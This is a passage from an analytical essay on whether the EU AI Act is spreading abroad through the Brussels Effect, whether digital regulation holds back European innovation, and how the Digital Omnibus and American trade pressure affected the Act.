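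Mok raises an objection that neither forecast considered in depth. Many governments now want AI models trained on their own languages and cultures, and national companies to build them. A company that sells only at home has no European sales to protect, so the Brussels Effect does not apply to it. But many smaller developers build on models from a few large suppliers and inherit whatever those suppliers did to satisfy the EU. Mok's objection is therefore stronger where countries train their own models from scratch than where they adapt someone else's.

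### European text without European values

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu worry about what happens if the Act does spread. The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power, and they have given it power to regulate the single market but no general power to protect fundamental rights. The EU therefore wrote the AI Act largely as a product-safety law, in which a provider checks its system against technical requirements before selling it, usually without an outside assessor.

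This works reasonably well for a machine that might injure someone, because an engineer can estimate how likely the injury is and how bad it would be. Almada and Radu argue that many violations of rights do not fit that calculation. Some can't be sensibly measured, and others build up from many small decisions, none of which is very harmful alone. Engineers also have to turn vague legal principles into software, so they end up deciding what those principles mean. A country that copies the Act may copy these weaknesses, and its citizens may believe that a compliant system respects their rights. Almada and Radu also feared that EU negotiators would pull a treaty on AI and human rights, then under discussion at the Council of Europe, towards the same approach.

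In Europe the Act works alongside the GDPR, anti-discrimination law and courts that enforce fundamental rights. Someone whom a hiring system rejects unfairly can turn to those laws even if the system passed every technical check. A country that copied the Act without having such laws would get little more than the technical checks. This objection is weaker for countries such as Brazil, which already has a privacy law modelled on the GDPR, and a product-safety law like the Act may still protect people better than no law. But the objection does undermine the common practice of measuring European influence by counting the countries whose laws look like Europe's.

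### What companies have done

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission promises those who do less paperwork and more legal certainty. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), while Meta declined and the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

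Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and large Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In January 2026 the entry still listed Meta as having refused. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, but has to prove its compliance in some other way.

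Bradford suggested in the New York Times that companies signed the code to build trust with users, to avoid other regulatory trouble and to streamline their policies around the world. Only the last motive would produce a Brussels Effect, and the signatures don't show which one mattered. The safety chapter is the most likely to change something outside Europe, because a company that tests a model before releasing it in Europe has also tested the model everyone else uses. But in 2023, well before the code existed, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities, so for them the code may mostly have turned an existing practice into a commitment to a regulator.

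The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47 percent of those that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels Effect that is "not yet broad-based" but visible.

The percentage describes a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those mentioned the Act. That is about 205 companies, of which roughly 96, or 3 percent of the whole sample, are based outside the EU. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the location of a company's headquarters doesn't determine whether the Act applies. Many of them are American technology and healthcare companies with a large European business, and Article 2 binds them for that business.

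A company can also cite a law without changing much. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion piece, welcomes the foundation's findings but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". The non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, but they may have been well run already, since they were careful enough to discuss a foreign law in their disclosures. Only 12.4 percent of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a human to review individual AI decisions.

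The Act's standards can also spread less visibly, through contracts. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in four African countries, points out that a company may have to meet these standards because a European customer writes them into a contract or tender, even where it is uncertain whether the Act applies. A small supplier may then find it simplest to keep one set of records for all its customers. Its customers at home would benefit too, though probably from better documentation rather than new rights.

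Labels on AI-generated content should be an easier case. Engler predicted that websites everywhere would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a notice costs almost nothing. About 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on marking AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. But even if a label appears worldwide, EU rules may not be the reason, since California has required some commercial and political bots to identify themselves since 2019. The best test would compare what one company does for European users and for others, as Frankenreiter did with privacy policies.

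### What governments have done

Bradford wrote in the New York Times essay that South Korea had passed "a version of the A.I. Act" and that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on AI laws. Anda Bologa, who surveyed such laws in 2025 for the think tank CEPA, found much less imitation.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, borrows European concepts of risk and transparency but leaves out most of what makes the European law strict. Bologa notes that developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with a ministry, with no outside audit, and that fines are capped at 30 million won, about €21,000. The EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, or up to €700 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

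Brazil has come closer to copying the EU's law. A bill from 2023 sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. The Senate approved it in late 2024 and sent it to the lower house, but by 2025 industry had got some of the high-risk provisions weakened. Canada's government proposed a similar law in 2022, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Peru has passed two AI laws that resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them.

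Bologa found few other countries following the EU's approach. Australia relied on its existing consumer and data laws, and in December 2025 its government set aside an earlier idea of mandatory AI guardrails. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, but it promotes the technology and contains no penalties. Switzerland chose to implement the Council of Europe's treaty by changing existing laws. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most single-market law anyway.

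Bradford also thought that American states might use the EU's rules as a template. Like the EU Act, Colorado's 2024 AI law uses the term "high-risk" and sets separate duties for those who build a system and those who use it. Its central duty, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, is a more American idea, and the legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code has similar provisions, but both resemble frameworks that developers had already written. Huq's objection that similar laws need not be copies applies well to California's law but only partly to Colorado's.

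The AI Act has spread more slowly than the GDPR for several good reasons. A country that copied the GDPR could hope for easier transfers of personal data from Europe, and the AI Act offers no comparable reward. Bologa adds that complying with the Act is expensive even before a product reaches the market, and that the Act is so complex that European lawyers struggle with it. The mechanism Bradford describes has also barely had time to work, because exporters have little reason to lobby at home for EU-style rules until they have had to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

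Crum thinks the Brussels Effect is the wrong model for AI. Regulators everywhere are unsure what the technology will do, so he expects them to watch each other and borrow whatever seems to work, with the EU learning from others as much as they learn from it. He calls this experimentalist governance. The Act suits it because many of its provisions prescribe procedures and leave the details for later. The safety frameworks show this kind of borrowing, as an idea that began inside American companies became part of a European code and a Californian law within about two years. Crum's model is less useful for explaining why those companies signed the European code. They needed access to the European market, as Bradford's theory would predict.

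## Does regulation hold Europe back, and can its rules survive American pressure?

Europe regulates AI models that it mostly does not build. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 large general-purpose models from American developers and three from European ones, and American chatbots get more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, as Nagrath reports. Many people blame strict rules for this weakness. Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in February 2025 that digital regulation had left the EU "late to the race", according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

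Bradford had already argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), an article for the *Northwestern University Law Review*, that Europe lacks technology giants mainly for reasons other than regulation, so it can keep its digital rules and still catch up. Democrats entered the article into the record of a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025.

### Why Bradford calls it a false choice

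Critics usually infer from a correlation that regulation holds European companies back. Europe has stricter rules than the United States, and its companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 percent for American companies.

Bradford's best objection to the claim that strict rules prevented a European Google is that none appeared while the rules were loose. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU opened its first antitrust investigation of Google only in 2010, and the GDPR came later. Until then, European law shielded platforms from liability much as Section 230 does in the United States. Bradford adds that European rules have mostly affected American giants, and few people think those companies stopped innovating.

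She also borrows the economist Michael Porter's argument that a strict rule can push companies to redesign their products, sometimes with gains that exceed the cost of compliance. Her example is Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether other companies' apps could track them. Meta's share price fell 26 percent in February 2022 after it disclosed that the change would cost it billions, while Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply. The example shows that privacy can clearly be profitable for a company that sells phones, but it is weak evidence for the GDPR, because Bradford herself describes Apple's policy as a business strategy and not only a response to European law. Apple also gained partly because it kept data that its rivals lost.

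The timing argument also has a gap, because the EU had a data protection directive from 1995. Tal Zarsky, a law professor, wrote in 2015 that if the whole world had strictly followed it, "we might not have had Facebook, Gmail, or Amazon". Bradford's article criticises Zarsky's work. He reviewed it generously for Jotwell in March 2025, but added that her arguments against the correlation "can be countered". The argument about American giants is the easiest to counter. Google said it had spent "hundreds of years of human time" on complying with the GDPR, which a company of ten people could not do, so Google's survival is weak evidence of how the law affected small companies.

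### Her four explanations

Bradford attributes the gap mainly to fragmented markets, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and weak recruitment of foreign talent.

The EU has a single market for goods such as cars and cheese, but much less of one for digital services. It has 24 official languages, and tax, copyright and consumer rules still vary by country. In 2015, cross-border services made up only 4 percent of the digital services Europeans consumed. Amazon could start by selling English-language books across the whole United States, whereas a co-founder of the Danish ticketing company Billetto complained that its home market was half the size of London.

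Bradford uses this point to defend EU digital laws. She says that without the GDPR, companies would face 27 national privacy laws, which would be worse for them than one strict law. That is a good reply to anyone who wants to repeal the GDPR without replacing it, but not to someone who wants a lighter law for the whole EU.

European start-ups also have less funding than American ones. American pension funds have invested freely in venture capital since the US government relaxed its rules in the late 1970s, while European pension funds still face tight restrictions. European founders have relied more on banks, which tend to avoid risky companies. Founders can often raise early funding, but their disadvantage grows when they need large sums to expand. European venture investment as a share of American investment is about half as large in later funding rounds as in early ones. More recent figures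 in *GDPR and Home Bias*, a paper on venture investment, show that the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion since 2013, while the EU has had 11.

Founders often begin with their own savings and credit, so a failed company can bankrupt its founder. Bankruptcy law is generally harsher in Europe, where it can take longer to escape old debts. In a survey the European Commission reported in 2002, 50 percent of Europeans called insolvency the greatest risk of starting a business, compared with 30 percent of Americans. Bankruptcy law is probably the weakest of Bradford's explanations. The survey is old, and a study of a Finnish bankruptcy reform, which she cites in a footnote, found no relationship between the reform and entrepreneurship.

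The evidence on talent is stronger. A 2018 study found that 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder. About 60 percent of top AI researchers work at American institutions and 11 percent in Europe. More than half of those in the United States came from abroad. Europe also loses its own founders. Patrick and John Collison, for example, grew up in Ireland but started the payments company Stripe in San Francisco. European universities often demand 25 percent of a company that begins on campus, and some ask for 50 percent, while MIT and Stanford rarely ask for more than 10 percent.

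Much of this is regulation as well, since governments set the limits on pension funds, insolvency law and visa rules. Bradford is therefore defending *digital* regulation and blaming other kinds. She also says that the complexity of European rules hurts companies more than their strictness does, but the EU's digital laws add to that complexity. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, counts nearly 100 technology laws in a decade and more than 270 bodies that regulate digital business at various levels of government.

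### What the GDPR cost

Bradford reports several studies that found harmful effects from the GDPR. The most striking is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which found that about a third of available apps disappeared from Google's app store and the number of new apps fell by half. Using an economic model of the market, it also estimates that the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

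Bradford objects that some of the missing apps were probably copies of others, so fewer apps need not mean less innovation. This objection has some merit, and Silicon Continent's *Is GDPR undermining innovation* notes that the remaining apps became somewhat less intrusive, as the EU intended. But nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so if half as many developers try, the market will probably lose some successes along with the copies.

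The GDPR may also have deterred investors. Jia and colleagues (2021), whom Bradford also cites, found that the number of venture deals in the EU fell relative to the United States after the GDPR. According to ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025), venture investment in European technology companies has fallen by 26 percent relative to the United States since the law passed. That relative fall could also reflect growth in American investment, such as the AI boom. ITIF puts the total gap in venture investment between 2015 and 2024 at $1.21 trillion, but some of it arose before the GDPR applied.

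Zarsky's Jotwell review calls the research on regulation and innovation inconclusive, with some studies showing less cutting-edge innovation and more innovation in areas related to compliance. Those results conflict with Bradford's claim that strict rules tend to produce more radical innovation than lenient ones. She cites a 2012 paper by the economist Knut Blind. A decade later, Blind and two colleagues studied the GDPR and found signs of the opposite, a shift from radical innovation towards small improvements.

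### Several causes at once

Even if Bradford is right about all four causes, digital rules may still do considerable harm, and shallow capital markets, one of those causes, could increase it. Engine, an American lobby group for start-ups, told the same House hearing that complying with the AI Act would cost more than $200,000 at first and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards. Its letter, printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025), says that a young start-up has about $50,000 a month to spend, so the initial cost would take four months of funding. If a European start-up had half as much to spend, the same cost would take eight months.

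Engine's estimate comes from a 2021 study of a draft law, and a start-up whose product is not high-risk would owe much less. Still, the example supports Bradford's advice to deepen Europe's capital markets. That would make the same rules easier to afford, so it is worth pursuing whatever one thinks of the AI Act. The example gives less support to her conclusion that the causal link between strict rules and a weak technology industry is "a perception, and not a reality". That conclusion goes further than her evidence, and elsewhere in the article she accepts that digital rules sometimes slow innovation.

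The Draghi report blames both regulation and the problems Bradford identifies for Europe's economy falling behind. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote it for the European Commission in September 2024. He found that disposable income per person had grown almost twice as fast in the United States as in Europe since 2000. According to a summary by ICLE, an American law and economics centre, the causes he identified include expensive energy, fragmented capital markets and poor conditions for venture capital. Draghi also thought Europe had too much regulation, including in technology.

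In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) argue that whether a rule helps or hinders innovation depends on its design and on whether companies have a realistic alternative to what it restricts. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks after the EU required a common standard that they had helped develop. Carbon pricing moved investment into green technology. The GDPR, by contrast, did not produce the thriving European privacy industry that lawmakers had hoped for. Meyers and de Streel conclude that in digital technology, Europe has often exported rules without producing companies that can compete globally.

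Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the project from Amazon, Booking.com and Microsoft, and from several public regulators. The paper advises scepticism when large companies demand deregulation that smaller rivals oppose, so it does not simply reflect those companies' interests.

American critics such as Nagrath argue instead that the AI Act burdens American companies, leaving them less to invest in competing with China. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the computing threshold for "systemic risk", seven are American and one is European. The maximum fine is 7 percent of turnover. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, that could reach almost $20 billion, compared with the about $13 billion a year its AI business brings in. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though.

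If American companies carry most of the burden, the Act is a poor explanation for why European companies trail them. Both complaints can be true only if a smaller burden does more damage to a smaller company. That is plausible, and the app study suggests that privacy rules had this effect. Bradford makes a good case that digital rules are not the main reason for Europe's weakness, but she does not show that the burden is small for young companies that depend on data.

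### Washington's campaign

American governments had complained about European digital rules for years, usually arguing that they discriminated against American companies. The second Trump administration also accused Europe of censoring speech and the EU of lacking democratic legitimacy. *Trump II vs. Digital Governance* (Velliet, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes the administration's methods, including investigations by embassies, entry bans, social media campaigns, and threats of tariffs and export controls.

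American pressure began with tariffs. In July 2025, after President Trump had announced a 30 percent tariff on European goods, the EU and the United States made a trade deal that capped the rate at 15 percent for most of them. A joint statement in August committed both to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the Commission insisted that it had not bargained away its laws. Within days, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or regulations, and demanded that they "show respect to America and our amazing tech companies".

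In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that relief from steel tariffs depended on changes to the EU's digital rules. The Commission nevertheless fined X €120 million in early December, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. On December 23 the State Department barred five people from entering the United States: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from organisations that fight disinformation and online hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex".

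Another tariff threat followed in January 2026, this time over Trump's demand for Greenland. It had nothing to do with technology, but it made security part of the dispute. By May, according to Bradford, the United States was telling Europe that it would face tariffs or lose security guarantees if it enforced its digital laws. In September, Meyers and de Streel described the pressure as growing.

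### Who wanted the Digital Omnibus?

During this dispute, the EU weakened the AI Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took effect on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. It delayed the start of the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028.

Europeans had their own reasons for the Commission's proposals, although the timing makes them look like a concession to Washington. Draghi published his report two months before Trump won re-election. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. Meyers and de Streel connect the proposals to a growing European belief that regulation had gone too far.

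The amendment's content also suggests that it was not designed as a concession to Trump. It left alone the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which are Washington's main targets. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which fall largely on American developers. It even added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. Still, American pressure probably strengthened the Europeans who already wanted a delay.

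Velliet warns, however, that any retreat weakens the EU's credibility and invites more demands. An American official who sees the EU postpone a law after a year of threats may conclude that threats work, even if the postponement was mainly a European idea.

### Refusing to give way

Bradford makes a similar argument about concessions. In May 2026 she and Noah Barkin, an adviser at the research firm Rhodium Group, debated Europe's prospects in *Can Europe Compete with the United States and China?* She said European leaders had tried "capitulation and submission", which only taught the Trump administration that bullying works (Barkin and Bradford, 2026).

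She thinks Europe should use its market as leverage instead. Many large American technology companies earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in the EU, so they would lose a great deal if Europeans stopped trusting them. She also wants an economic security council, a proposal she credits to the Dutch historian Luuk van Middelaar, which would bring together the officials responsible for trade, defence and technology. The EU has usually handled these subjects separately, which leaves it badly placed when the US government responds to a fine on a platform by threatening European security.

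The events of 2025 support her claim that concessions did not stop American threats, since new ones came within days of the August statement. They can't show that refusal would have worked better. The Greenland dispute is the closest thing to a test, because the EU threatened economic retaliation and Trump backed down. But Rosa Balfour, who moderated the debate, had argued in January that financial markets forced him to.

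Europe's leverage is also harder to use against a government than against a company. The American government can respond with tariffs or by withholding military support, and Europe still depends on American cloud services and payment systems. Bradford acknowledges that dependence but replies that the United States depends on Europe too. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing advanced chips. Barkin, who thinks China is the greater threat, says using such leverage would take more unity among European countries and a willingness to accept short-term pain.

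This differs from Bradford's original theory, in which foreign governments could do little about EU rules. The theory barely addressed governments that punish Europe in a different field, and her 2020 list of threats did not include a campaign like this one. In Carnegie Europe's recorded debate, *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, she says she "could not predict" the politicisation of EU rules when she wrote about the Brussels Effect, or even when she wrote *Digital Empires*.

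### Does her language help Europe's opponents?

In *Trump's EU foreign policy, implicated scholarship and the 'Brussels Effect'* (2026, University of Southampton), Uta Kohl says she thinks Bradford's work made the conflict worse. She objects to the subtitle of Bradford's book, *How the European Union Rules the World*, which she says invites readers to ask why Europe should rule anyone and so lends credibility to complaints about European overreach. Bradford also opened her 2012 article by telling Americans that EU rules affected their makeup, cereal, software and Facebook settings before 8:30 in the morning.

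Kohl argues that influence has run from the United States to Europe and elsewhere. Section 230 has spread to more than 60 jurisdictions, and American platforms brought to Europe the habits they had formed under permissive American law. Those habits went unchallenged there for decades. She calls this the "Washington Effect" and sees European platform laws as a defence against it. She adds that a company that follows EU rules outside Europe is making its own commercial decision.

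She is right that the subtitle overstates the theory, since companies can often confine an EU rule to Europe. European politicians also liked the slogan and proudly repeated it, which made the EU sound more ambitious than its laws are.

The slogan is much less likely to have done much to cause American hostility. Kohl does not identify an American decision that depended on it, and billions of dollars in fines and lost advertising gave the platforms reason to complain with or without it. Bradford also agrees with Kohl about companies' commercial motives, so her theory contains part of Kohl's defence of the EU. Still, Bradford called Europe an "empire" in her next book, which was unlikely to reassure officials in Washington.
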